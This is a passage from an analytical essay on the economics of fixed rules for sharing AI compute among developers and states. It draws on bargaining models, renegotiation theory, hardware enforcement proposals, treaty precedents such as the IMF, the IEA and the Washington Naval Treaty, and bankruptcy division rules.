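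In Fearon's numerical example, each state gains 5 a year from its less favoured deal and 6 from its favourite, so *s* is 1 and *w* is 10. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. If the states are more patient and discount the future at 5%, the expected wait doubles to two years, because each state has more to win by holding out and loses less by conceding later. A longer-lasting deal has a similar effect, so a ban on renegotiation can lengthen the first round of talks.

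The longer wait does not increase the proportional loss, however. In the least efficient equilibrium, each side expects only what it would have received by conceding on the first day. Together they expect the equivalent of 10 a year, when immediate agreement would have given them 11. This 9% loss is the same whether they discount at 5% or 20%, and it is the same for deals of different lengths. In this model, one fight over a 20-year rule would therefore lose the two sides about the same fraction as ten fights over two-year quotas. The rule would save staff time and avoid the repeated risk of breakdown, but it would not reduce the proportion lost to delay. The calculation also excludes any harm to outsiders if two AI powers spend two years arguing over an agreement meant to protect everyone.

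Fearon found some support for the theory in trade negotiations. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the main concessions just before the US negotiators' authority expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Governments usually agree much faster on short-term measures, such as joint intervention in currency markets. But Fearon called his assessment preliminary, because it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future, and because complexity and domestic politics also slow talks.

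The prediction is weaker when the parties can choose from many compromises. Fearon acknowledged that some models of this kind predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. In talks with many parties, a holdout also risks exclusion. If a small developer demands too much, the others might go ahead without it. The threat of exclusion would not work against the United States, which hosts most of the world's high-performance AI compute, and would be less effective against a state that can get chips through a bilateral deal.

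Parties may also agree quickly because they do not expect anyone to enforce the terms. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain seriously over such terms. If developers accept a sharing formula after a week of talks, it could be because the formula is fair or because none of them expects to follow it.

### Not knowing one's future position

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the constitutional economists Brennan and Buchanan argued that people choosing a lasting rule often cannot tell how it will affect them. The longer the rule will last, the harder this is to foresee. They argued that this "veil of uncertainty" makes people more willing to accept rules that are good for the group, so durable rules might be easier to agree on.

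Two developers might have to choose between dividing a pool equally and dividing it in proportion to chips supplied, where one of them will supply 70% and the other 30%. If A knows that it will be the larger supplier, it gains 20 points from the proportional rule and has a strong reason to insist on it. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of being the larger, its expected share under the proportional rule is

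0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54,

so it gains only 4 points on average. At even odds it gains nothing. If A dislikes risk, it may then prefer the equal split. Experiments in which negotiators learn their roles only after reading the case point the same way.

The parties can also agree easily because one of them is wrong about which will supply more. If each developer is confident that it will be the larger supplier, both will favour the proportional rule and may sign it at once. The one that turns out to be smaller will then have a reason to reopen it.

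The argument probably has some force among leading AI developers, because they have to guess which models will succeed, what chips will cost, and how much compute they will own rather than rent. A developer that relies on rented chips today might prefer a rule based on use, but it could own its data centres in five years. Its position relative to a start-up or a university is much easier to predict. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have been increasing their share, so they have little reason to expect to need a small developer's allowance soon.

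States know even more about their positions. They know roughly how much compute they host now, and they can largely anticipate new data centres from the land, electricity and chips these need. A government can therefore predict roughly what a compute-sharing formula would give it over the next few years. Predicting this over 20 years would be much harder, but if leaders care mainly about the near future, this uncertainty will not make them much more flexible now. Negotiators could delay the rule's start date to make positions less predictable, though existing chips would lose much of their value in the meantime.

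### Tuna catches and IMF quotas

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission has spent years trying to agree on a rule for dividing catches. Its members include coastal states such as the Maldives and distant fishing powers such as Japan and the European Union. The commission called for an allocation system in 2010, and its committee on allocation criteria first met in 2011. By 2025 the committee had met more than ten times, but the commission had not adopted a rule.

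One of the main disputes is over who gets credit for past catches. When a Spanish vessel has caught tuna in Seychelles waters, the European Union wants the catch counted towards its own record, while coastal states want it credited to the country whose waters it came from. Each side can see which method would give it more fish. An AI agreement could raise the same problem if an American company owned chips in a data centre in the Gulf.

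The commission agreed on temporary limits more quickly. In 2016 it adopted cuts in yellowfin tuna catches, although several members, including India, later exempted themselves from a 2021 version by objecting to it. This fits Fearon's argument better than Brennan and Buchanan's, since the permanent rule has been harder to agree on than the temporary one. But it is weak evidence against the veil of uncertainty, because coastlines do not move and fishing fleets change slowly, so the members have never been very uncertain about their positions.

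The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a formula for its members' quotas, which determine how much each member pays in and most of its voting power, and affect how much it can borrow. The formula adopted in 2008 gives 50% of the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30% to its openness, 15% to the variability of its trade and capital flows, and 5% to its reserves. But members treat the result as a guide and still negotiate the quotas. Any change to the quotas needs 85% of the votes, and the United States can block it because it has about 16.5%.

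In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of the total to fast-growing and underrepresented economies. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The members were supposed to finish reviewing the quota formula by January 2013, but they could not agree on a replacement. The next general review of quotas ended in February 2020 without an increase.

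In December 2023 the IMF's members approved a 50% increase in every member's quota. This was easier to agree on because they had to settle only one number, as Weitzman's argument would suggest. But the equal increase left every member's share unchanged, so China's remained well below what the formula would give it. The members asked the executive board to develop options by June 2025 for changing the shares, including a possible new formula. By late 2025 they had not adopted a new formula.

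## Why agreed shares are reopened and what can prevent it

The third premise of the case for fixed rules is that an agreed rule will hold as chips age, rivals grow and some members find they could do better elsewhere. Whether it does depends mostly on what a dissatisfied party gains by leaving and on what happens to the shares if talks about changing them fail.

Two developers, as before, can make 20 each alone and 100 together, and they have agreed to split the proceeds equally. A then finds a cheap source of chips and could make 60 alone. If they bargained again, A would get its 60 plus half of the 20 left after each takes what it could make alone, or 70, and B would get 30. The equal split gives A only 50, which is 10 less than it could make alone, so A will keep to it only if leaving would cost it more than 10.

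If leaving costs 8, A's alternative is worth 52. B would have only 20 without A, so it should offer A more than the rule does. Anything above 52 would keep A in, and an equal split of what they gain by staying together would give A 66. If leaving costs 12, A's alternative is worth 48, and A would not carry out a threat to leave as long as the rule's equal split continues when talks fail. Failure in the first negotiation would have left each developer on its own, but now it leaves the rule in force, so A gets nothing extra unless it would actually prefer to leave. An agreement that lapses whenever the parties fail to renew it gives up this protection, because A can then bargain from 60 again and get 70.

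The rule becomes harder to sustain when one party's outside option grows faster than its share of the pool. If the pool and both outside options tripled instead, each developer would get 150 under the rule and could make only 60 alone, so neither would want to leave.

### Investment that never happens

The expectation that shares will be reopened can discourage investment even if no one has asked to reopen them. Suppose B can spend 15 on software that adds 40 to a pool of 100. If B is sure of receiving half the pool, it gets 20 of the added 40 and gains 5. If it expects A to reset the shares to 70–30 in A's favor, it gets only 12, less than it spent, so it doesn't invest and the pool stays at 100. Economists call this hold-up, where one party declines to make a worthwhile investment because it expects another to take too much of the return.

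A gains nothing from B's fear, since it ends up with 70% of 100 and would have had the same 70 as half of a pool of 140. B ends up with 30 instead of 55. A would therefore lose nothing by promising to leave the shares alone, but once B had spent the 15, A could get 98 by breaking the promise. B knows this, so the promise needs a means of enforcement.

B breaks even at a share of 37.5%, so it should invest if it thinks the chance of a reset to 30% is below five in eight. Its decision also depends on how the parties would reset the shares. If they redid the whole Nash calculation after the investment, B would get half of the extra 40 and would still invest. But software is easy to copy, and if A could leave with a copy and use it to make 20 more by itself, its alternative would rise to 80. The new bargain would then give A 100 and B 40, so B would have spent 15 to gain 10.

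### Changes that suit everyone and demands backed by threats

Some reopenings are harmless. If A has a model ready to train in March and B has one ready in June, both gain by swapping compute hours, and a rule that forbade the swap would be wasteful. But if the parties will always agree to a change that benefits them both, some of the penalties in their agreement may be worthless.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) explains how renegotiation can undermine an agreement. In the standard theory, two players who interact repeatedly can cooperate because each threatens to stop cooperating permanently if the other cheats. Theorists count the threat as credible if neither player would want to abandon the punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin objected that the players could agree to abandon it together. After one of them cheats, both would do better to resume cooperating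 than to carry out the punishment, and a player who foresees this has little to fear from cheating.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. An agreement specifies what the players should do after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if nothing it prescribes after one history is better for both players than what it prescribes after another. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both players prefer the cooperation that the same agreement prescribes when nobody has cheated.

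A compute pool that punishes overuse by shutting the cluster for six months fails for the same reason. The innocent members also lose their hours, so after a week or two they may be glad to forgive. A pool that moves hours from the offender to the others gives them no reason to relent. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem requires roughly this kind of punishment for each player, one that leaves the offender worse off than normal cooperation, even when it resists as best it can, and leaves the other player at least as well off. If such punishments exist and the players care enough about the future, cooperation can survive renegotiation. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.

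The test has limits that matter for AI. The theorem covers two players who face the same game in every round, so neither player's outside option changes. Economists have also not settled on one definition. Farrell and Maskin proposed a stronger one, which they preferred, but some games cannot satisfy it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes modelling renegotiation as a longstanding challenge.

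A's demand for 70 differs from forgiveness. It takes 20 from B compared with the equal split, and it benefits both developers only compared with a breakup, which would leave A with 60 and B with 20. A rule can therefore pass Farrell and Maskin's test and still be reopened when one developer threatens to leave. B might sign either kind of change, so a better check is whether B would still want the change if A could not leave. B would still want to swap March hours for June hours, but it would not give up 20.

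### Commitments made jointly and alone

A joint commitment binds both developers to the same division, and neither can withdraw without the other's agreement. Thomas Schelling described a more aggressive kind of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer who visibly makes itself unable to accept less can get better terms, because the other side must then choose between those terms and no deal. In the original case, where each developer could make 20 alone, A might publicly promise its shareholders that it will never accept less than 70. If B believes A cannot back down, B should accept 30.

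But B can make the same promise, and then the two demands add up to 140 with only 100 to divide. Suppose each developer must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to commit to 70 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they get 20 each. Committing therefore helps a developer if the other stays flexible and hurts it if the other also commits. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits two times out of three. Both commit in four cases out of nine, and each developer averages about 37 instead of the 50 it would have received under a joint commitment.

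Fairness principles are useful for this tactic because abandoning them is embarrassing. A developer with 70% of the chips can declare that it will accept only a division by chips supplied, while its partner declares that it will accept only equal shares. Both are proposing a fixed rule, but the developer's 70% and the partner's 50% add up to 120% of what there is to divide.

A developer can also make a pledge to no one in particular, as OpenAI did when it promised 20% of its compute to safety research. This is not a joint commitment either, because the developer can drop it without anyone else's agreement.

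### A pause that gets harder to keep

A party's alternative to an agreement can improve even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, preprint, November 2026) shows this with a model of two rival states that pause the development of more capable AI. The model concerns a pause rather than a division of compute, but any long agreement about AI would have the same problem, in which the parties freeze one quantity while another that affects their bargaining strength keeps growing.

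The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly broke the pause while the leader kept to it, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because at first 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. Both states keep adding chips during the pause, and total compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more compute to close the same gap, so it needs only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years.

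Gan assigns each state four payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff to each state |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Monitors catch a cheat at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they catch it within the response time *w*, the rival restarts and both states end up racing. The chance that a cheat escapes is e^(−*mw*), so a state has no reason to cheat if

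3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. When the follower needs 12 months, 0.032 findings a month is enough. That gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but the loss from being caught is large enough to deter.

Monitoring costs each state 27*m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056. At that rate the response time has to be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9. From then on the states could still deter cheating, but only by spending more than the pause is worth to them.

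Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and how long cooperation lasts depends heavily on them. Halving the monitoring cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, after which the planned 36-month pause is too close to its end for cheating to succeed. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation lasts until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the leader gets 60% of the control that the two states would share in a race, instead of half, cooperation lasts less than three months, because the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

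Gan also assumes, but does not show, that even a temporary lead over a paused rival is valuable. In one simulation, the follower passes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. When Gan replaced the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from the scenario the model is based on, the leader's threat to restart was not credible at first, and cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model leaves out repeated renewal and renegotiation, which could make agreement easier.

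The shrinking response time is a more robust result than the 18.9 months, which is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The response time shrinks because compute grows, and it does so in every variant where there was any time to respond at the start. A sharing agreement that fixed each state's hours on a joint cluster but let each build as many data centres as it liked elsewhere would have much the same weakness.

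The states can slow the decline through the terms of their agreement. In Gan's example, if both commit to the same safety research during the pause, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because the research makes the pause more valuable without making cheating more attractive. A limit on new chips should also help by slowing the growth that shortens the response time, but the states would have to monitor that limit too.

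### Defaults, votes and deposits

A rule is harder to reopen if it takes effect without anyone's approval. If software assigns the hours on a shared cluster each month from the latest count of chips, a dissatisfied member has to persuade the others to stop it. But if a committee has to approve each month's allocation unanimously, that member can withhold its vote until it gets a concession. Automatic execution works best where no member controls the machines alone, because a member that owns the building can still cut the power.

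Supermajorities protect members from a different danger, that the others will vote to take their shares. In a pool with ten votes where a change needs seven, any group with four can block it. Supermajorities also protect members that the formula favours too much, as the United States' veto over IMF quotas shows. But a veto is of little use against a member that can leave. B could refuse A's demand for 70, but if A's alternative is worth more than the rule gives it, A will leave and B will have 20.

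The parties can directly raise the cost of leaving by having a third party hold a deposit. If A deposits 15 with a neutral bank and forfeits it on exit, leaving is worth only 45 to A, and the equal split holds. Whether this deters A depends on who gets the forfeited money. If the contract sends it to a charity, then once A has left, A and B would both rather have the bank return the 15 and split it between them. If A expects this, leaving costs it only 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would gain by leaving without a deposit, and its threat to leave works again. If the contract pays the deposit to B, B has no reason to give any of it back. B also has no reason to drive A out for the money, because it would have 35 after A's exit and has 50 now.

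A deposit of chips is less reliable because chips lose value. At the 3% monthly loss used earlier, chips worth 15 would be worth less than 10 after 14 months, and A would then gain by abandoning them. The bigger difficulty is choosing the amount. A deposit of 15 stops working if A's alternative rises above 65, but A may refuse to join if it must deposit 50. States may also struggle to find a custodian that every party trusts and none can pressure.

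### Chips that enforce a signed ruleset

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the enforcement inside the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could prove facts about how the chip was used, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the details to other parties. It could also block computations that break a set of rules. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could disable the chip for good.

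The parties would control the rules through cryptographic signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic version in which a chip accepts new rules only if every one of a small group of states or blocs has signed them. A state could announce its exit, but the old rules would still bind its chips. In the example of the two developers, this would lower A's outside option. If 15 of the 60 that A could make alone depended on chips bound by the ruleset, leaving would be worth 45, and A would stay.

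This method works best for rules about quantities. A processor can count operations or check whether a licence has expired, so it could enforce a ceiling on each member's use. It can't easily detect whether a member is using the results for medicine or weapons, because that depends on what happens after the computation ends.

The update process also creates opportunities for hold-up. Chips need updates to fix errors and to stop users from keeping old rules, so Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after, say, three months. If the states had not agreed on a new one by then, the chips would lock, so any one state could threaten to withhold its signature and demand something in return. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules. But with only three signatories, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If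 a single signature were enough, a state could approve strict new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Instead of locking, chips could fall back on a restrictive basic ruleset that still allowed small computations, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first.

A more serious danger is that one state finds a way around the mechanism. Its own chips would be free while everyone else's remained bound, and it could use its veto to block a repair. Aarne and Petrie illustrate the effect with a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating does not pay if

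*V* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1,

where *V* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that whoever cheats first wins it. If *V* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. These values are judgements by Aarne and Petrie, and governments might hold quite different ones.

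A power that breaks locked chips in secret may get a long head start, which raises *p*. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that chips which only verify compliance, and leave each side free to respond, would probably make an agreement more stable. But if such an agreement broke down, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Locked chips become more attractive if a few hours of cheating could decide the outcome, but Aarne and Petrie considered that possibility implausible.

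None of this was ready for use when Petrie and colleagues wrote. They were confident that some version was feasible, but they listed several unsolved technical problems and expected early versions to compromise on security. Inspectors would also have to oversee the factories. If 1,000 devices were compromised, taking apart one in every thousand finished devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. A state that can make its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the mechanism. The other states would at least have time to react, which a signed agreement alone would not give them.

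### What rigidity costs

The locks that stop A from extracting a concession can also stop both developers from correcting a bad formula. If they counted chips in 2026 by a measure that no longer reflects performance in 2029, both may want a new measure but may not be able to agree on which one, because every replacement moves hours from one developer to the other. An agreement can deal with this by setting a time for reopening in advance.

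*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model of when this is worthwhile. In the model, states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, and they learn as it operates. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise in the outcomes makes them less likely to want this, presumably because a state learns little about an agreement when its results vary for unrelated reasons. Koremenos's later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested related predictions on a random sample of agreements and found strong support for them. States use limited terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are costly.

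The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas that also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over lasting terms. AI developers are probably in a similar position, since some expect to grow much faster than others.

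A limited term brings back some of the hold-up problem, and a shorter term brings back more of it. Suppose B's software adds 10 to the pool in each of four years, for the same total of 40. With half of the returns, B gets 5 a year. If the parties reset the shares to 70–30 after two years, B gets 5, 5, 3 and 3, or 16 in all, which is still just enough to justify its investment of 15. If they reset the shares after one year, B gets 14 and does not invest. Even under a long term, B will stop making such investments when less than two years remain. The parties could avoid this by applying a reset only to the returns on later investments, but they would then need to track which returns came from which investment.

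*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) applies planned renegotiation to an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. The states would presumably want to raise the cap once AI was safer, but they cannot yet say what would be safe enough. Finke suggests that they apply the cap at once and give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for raising it. The states would then need to agree to the proposal, and if they could not, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

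This avoids setting a safety test before anyone knows how to write one. Finke also considered simpler conditions and found faults in each. For example, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race, and reaching the date wouldn't show that the risks had fallen. A lack of accidents under the cap would be weak evidence about what would happen without it, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

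Finke's proposal is weakest when the states disagree after five years. If the cap ends unless they renew it, the state that would do best in a race can demand a concession in return for its vote. If the cap continues unless they end it, a state that benefits from holding others back can demand a concession for agreeing to end it. For a sharing rule, continuing the old shares for a limited time is probably the safer default, because A could not gain the chance to bargain from 60 just by waiting for the agreement to expire. This default would not be safe if the old shares had become so unfavourable to A that it would gain more than it lost by leaving.

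Finke would also let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so this period should give signatories time to respond if an outside state started to build one. Four months is fairly short. Of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, 28% had a notice period of about that length or less. For a shared cluster, a useful notice period would last as long as the remaining members need to replace the departing member's chips.

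Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end such a cap. Finke surveyed a range of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most instead covered states that wanted to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

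The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a division of shares. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. The treaty's exit clause required two years' notice, so when Japan gave notice in December 1934, the other navies had two years' warning before the treaty and its ratio expired at the end of 1936.

### Oil sharing in 1979

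The International Energy Agency (IEA) had an unusually strong rule for dividing a scarce resource. Oil-importing states founded the agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and agreed on a formula for sharing oil in an emergency. If the group lost at least 7% of its normal supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reached 12%. Each member was then entitled to its normal consumption minus the required cut and the oil it was supposed to draw from its reserves. Members with more oil than they were entitled to had to pass some on to members with less.

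The founders also made the rule nearly automatic. Once the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen far enough, the measures would take effect unless a special majority of members voted to stop them. A government with plenty of oil could not prevent sharing simply by refusing to approve it.

The 1979 revolution in Iran tested the system. Iranian exports stopped for about two months, but other producers pumped more. The group's loss stayed below 7%, which was too small to trigger the formula for the group, although buyers rushed to fill their storage tanks and the price of oil more than doubled within about a year and a half. In March the members agreed to reduce their demand for oil by about 5%, but each government decided how. A separate trigger allowed a single member to ask for help if its own supply fell by 7%. Sweden asked, and the agency dealt with the request informally instead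 of activating the formula.

No member had to reopen the shares, because they never came into force. The founders had protected the formula against members that might refuse to deliver, but they had written its trigger for a physical shortage like the one in 1973, and most of the damage in 1979 came from higher prices. In 1984 the members added a looser procedure for releasing reserves together during smaller disruptions. They used it during the Gulf War in 1991 and have coordinated releases several times since, but they have never activated the original formula for the group. A compute pool that shares hours only when a member loses 7% of its chips could likewise fail to respond to some emergencies, such as a tripling of rents while every chip kept working.

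### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a formula for sharing the gains from AI. Its controlling nonprofit set up a company that could take outside money but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose stated purpose was to make AI benefit humanity.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped returns with ordinary shares, and it completed the change in October. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if their price rose enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that the cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate the most advanced AI, but made less sense with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed a lot of money, and new investors could invest elsewhere. SoftBank, for example, had the right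 to reduce a large investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Whether the nonprofit lost by this change depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the limits on all investors' returns add up to 100. In a simplified version of the old arrangement, the nonprofit gets only what OpenAI produces beyond the first 100. Under the new one, it gets 26% of whatever OpenAI produces, leaving aside the right to extra shares. If OpenAI produces 100, the nonprofit gets 26 instead of nothing. At about 135, it gets the same amount under both arrangements. If OpenAI produces 500, the nonprofit gets 130 instead of 400.

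The change therefore combined the two kinds of reopening. It gave the nonprofit something in outcomes where the cap would have yielded little or nothing, and it helped OpenAI raise money, which stood to benefit the nonprofit too. But the nonprofit lost the most if AI produced enormous profits, which was the case the cap was meant for. Investors could also press for the change by withholding money that OpenAI needed.

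Very little prevented OpenAI from removing its profit cap. The cap was part of the company's own structure, and the people who were supposed to benefit from the excess profits had no vote and no contract. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Instead, they negotiated conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control of the company, and let OpenAI remove the cap.

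## What makes a division fair and what people accept

The fourth premise of the case for fixed rules is that the parties will accept the resulting division as fair. This is hard to secure, because several formulas can reasonably be considered fair and they produce very different shares. People also tend to think the formula that favours them is the fair one, and they seldom suspect themselves of bias.

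### Four ways to divide a shortage

Suppose a compute pool has promised 80 units a month to developer A, 50 to B and 30 to C. A power shortage then leaves it with only 100 units to meet claims of 160. Economists call this a claims problem, in which a resource is too small to meet all the claims on it. The survey *Claims Problems* (2014) traces its formal study to O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982), which expressed mathematically disputes that societies had been settling since antiquity.

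The problem consists of an amount *E* and a list of claims that add up to at least *E*. A solution is a list of awards that add up to exactly *E*. Four well-known rules give these awards for the pool:

| Rule | A (claims 80) | B (claims 50) | C (claims 30) | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 31.25 | 18.75 | Every unit claimed counts the same |
| Constrained equal awards | 35 | 35 | 30 | Every party gets the same, up to its claim |
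| Constrained equal losses | 60 | 30 | 10 | Every party goes short by the same amount, up to its claim |
| Talmud rule | 57.5 | 27.5 | 15 | Any two parties split equally what both of them claim |

Proportional division meets 62.5% of each claim, because the 100 available is 62.5% of the 160 claimed. Modern bankruptcy law often uses this method. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) notes that it treats every dollar of debt alike, whoever is owed it, and that this is not the only reasonable way to be fair.

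Constrained equal awards instead gives each party the same amount, up to its claim. Each gets 30 units, which meets C's claim in full, and A and B split the remaining 10. The medieval jurist Maimonides adopted this rule for creditors. Constrained equal losses divides the shortfall of 60 equally, so each party gets 20 units less than it claimed.

Both rules divide something equally, but C gets 30 units under one and 10 under the other. The choice may depend on how the pool's manager describes the problem. "We have 100 units to hand out" suggests equal awards, while "we are 60 units short" suggests equal losses. Maimonides used both. When every bidder at an auction backed out and left the seller with a loss, he made the bidders share it equally. Aumann and Maschler point out that creditors may also see a bankruptcy as a loss, since they end up with less than they lent.

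The Talmud rule comes from a dispute over a garment. One person claims all of it and another claims half, and the Talmud awards them three quarters and one quarter. The person who claims half has conceded the other half, so they split equally only the half they both claim. Aumann and Maschler extended this to larger groups by requiring every pair to divide its combined award in the same way. A and B get 85 units between them in the example. B claims 50, so it concedes 35 to A, and A claims 80, so it concedes 5 to B. They split the other 45 equally, which gives A 57.5 and B 27.5. Aumann and Maschler proved that exactly one division meets this requirement.

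Their proof solved an old puzzle about another case in the Talmud, in which three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is worth 100, each gets a third, which looks like equal division. If it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional. But if it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which looks like neither. The garment principle produces all three results.

A simpler way to calculate the Talmud rule is to compare the pool with half the total of all claims. If the pool is smaller, the parties get equal awards, but nobody gets more than half of its claim. If the pool is larger, they bear equal losses, but nobody loses more than half of its claim. In the example, C loses half of its claim, or 15 units, and A and B lose 22.5 each. Aumann and Maschler suggested a psychological reason for the switch: people who get most of a claim think about what is missing,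 while people who get little are glad to get anything. They thought it unjust for some parties to get more than half of their claims while others get less than half. Equal awards has this result in the example, since C gets its whole claim and A gets 44% of its own. Equal losses also has it, but there A gets more than half of its claim and C gets less than half.

If the developers voted, the equal awards rule would win, because B and C both do better under it than under any of the other three rules. A does worst under that rule and could give a respectable reason for preferring any of the others.

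### Exaggerated claims and departures

The rules also differ in how much a party can gain by exaggerating. Suppose C doubles its claim to 60 and nobody objects:

| Rule | C's award if it claims 30 | C's award if it claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 18.75 | 31.6 |
| Constrained equal awards | 30 | 33.3 |
| Constrained equal losses | 10 | 30 |
| Talmud rule | 15 | 30 |

C gains the least under equal awards, because it cannot get more than a third of the pool, whatever it asks for, as long as A and B each claim more than a third. But A gets only 35 units even if it really needs 80. Equal awards is therefore reasonable when the claims are requests that nobody can check, but proportional division is safer when they are audited facts, such as the number of chips each party supplied.

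A rule could also cap each claim at the size of the pool. Aumann and Maschler mention the argument for this, that nobody can get more than there is. If C claimed 300 units, proportional division would give it 70 of the 100. With its claim capped at 100, it would get about 43.

The cap can change the remaining members' awards when one member leaves. Suppose C leaves with its 43 units, and A and B apply the same rule to the remaining 57. The cap on A's claim falls from 100 to 57, which cuts A's award from 35 units to 30 and gives the difference to B. Equal awards, the Talmud rule and proportional division without a cap would all have left A's and B's awards unchanged. Aumann and Maschler call a rule with this property self-consistent. Such a rule helps a pool avoid renegotiation, because a member can leave with its award without giving the others a reason to reopen theirs.

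### Contribution, population and need

All of these rules start from settled claims. Parties to an AI agreement would also have to decide what gives them a claim. The usual options are what a party contributed, how many people it represents and how much it needs.

Suppose three states create a pool of 100 units. State A supplied 70, B supplied 25 and C supplied 5. Their populations are 10, 30 and 60 million, respectively. To measure need, they agree that every state should have 1.5 units per million people, and they count the 20, 15 and 5 units that A, B and C own outside the pool. A already has more than its target of 15, B is 30 units short and C is 85 short. The combined shortfall of 115 is more than the pool can cover, so they divide the pool in proportion to the shortfalls.

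| Principle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Population | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Need | 0 | 26 | 74 |

Supporters of division by contribution argue that the parties that paid for a resource should get it, and that they will supply more if they do. But a state's ability to contribute depends on how rich it already is. Division by population treats every person alike, but it gives two states of equal population the same amount even if one has no computers and the other has plenty. Division by need puts compute where it is scarcest, but it requires a standard of how much is enough, which governments can dispute indefinitely.

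Dividing by need can also discourage a state from helping itself. If C built 10 units of its own, its shortfall would drop to 75 and its award would drop from 73.9 to 71.4, offsetting a quarter of what it had built. If the pool were large enough to cover every shortfall, C's award would drop by the full 10.

Climate negotiators have argued over similar principles for decades. Lange, Löschel and colleagues, in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, describe an egalitarian rule that gives each country emission rights in proportion to its population. Their sovereignty rule allocates rights in proportion to current emissions, so existing users keep their shares. Applied to compute, the sovereignty rule would divide it by what each state hosts now, which would give the United States around 75% of high-performance AI compute. Division by population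 would give it about 4%. The sovereignty rule can give results similar to division by contribution, but its justification is weaker, because a state may host many chips without sharing any.

Other principles on their list divide costs. Countries can pay in proportion to their emissions (the polluter pays) or to their national income (ability to pay), and poor countries can be exempt until their income reaches a certain level.

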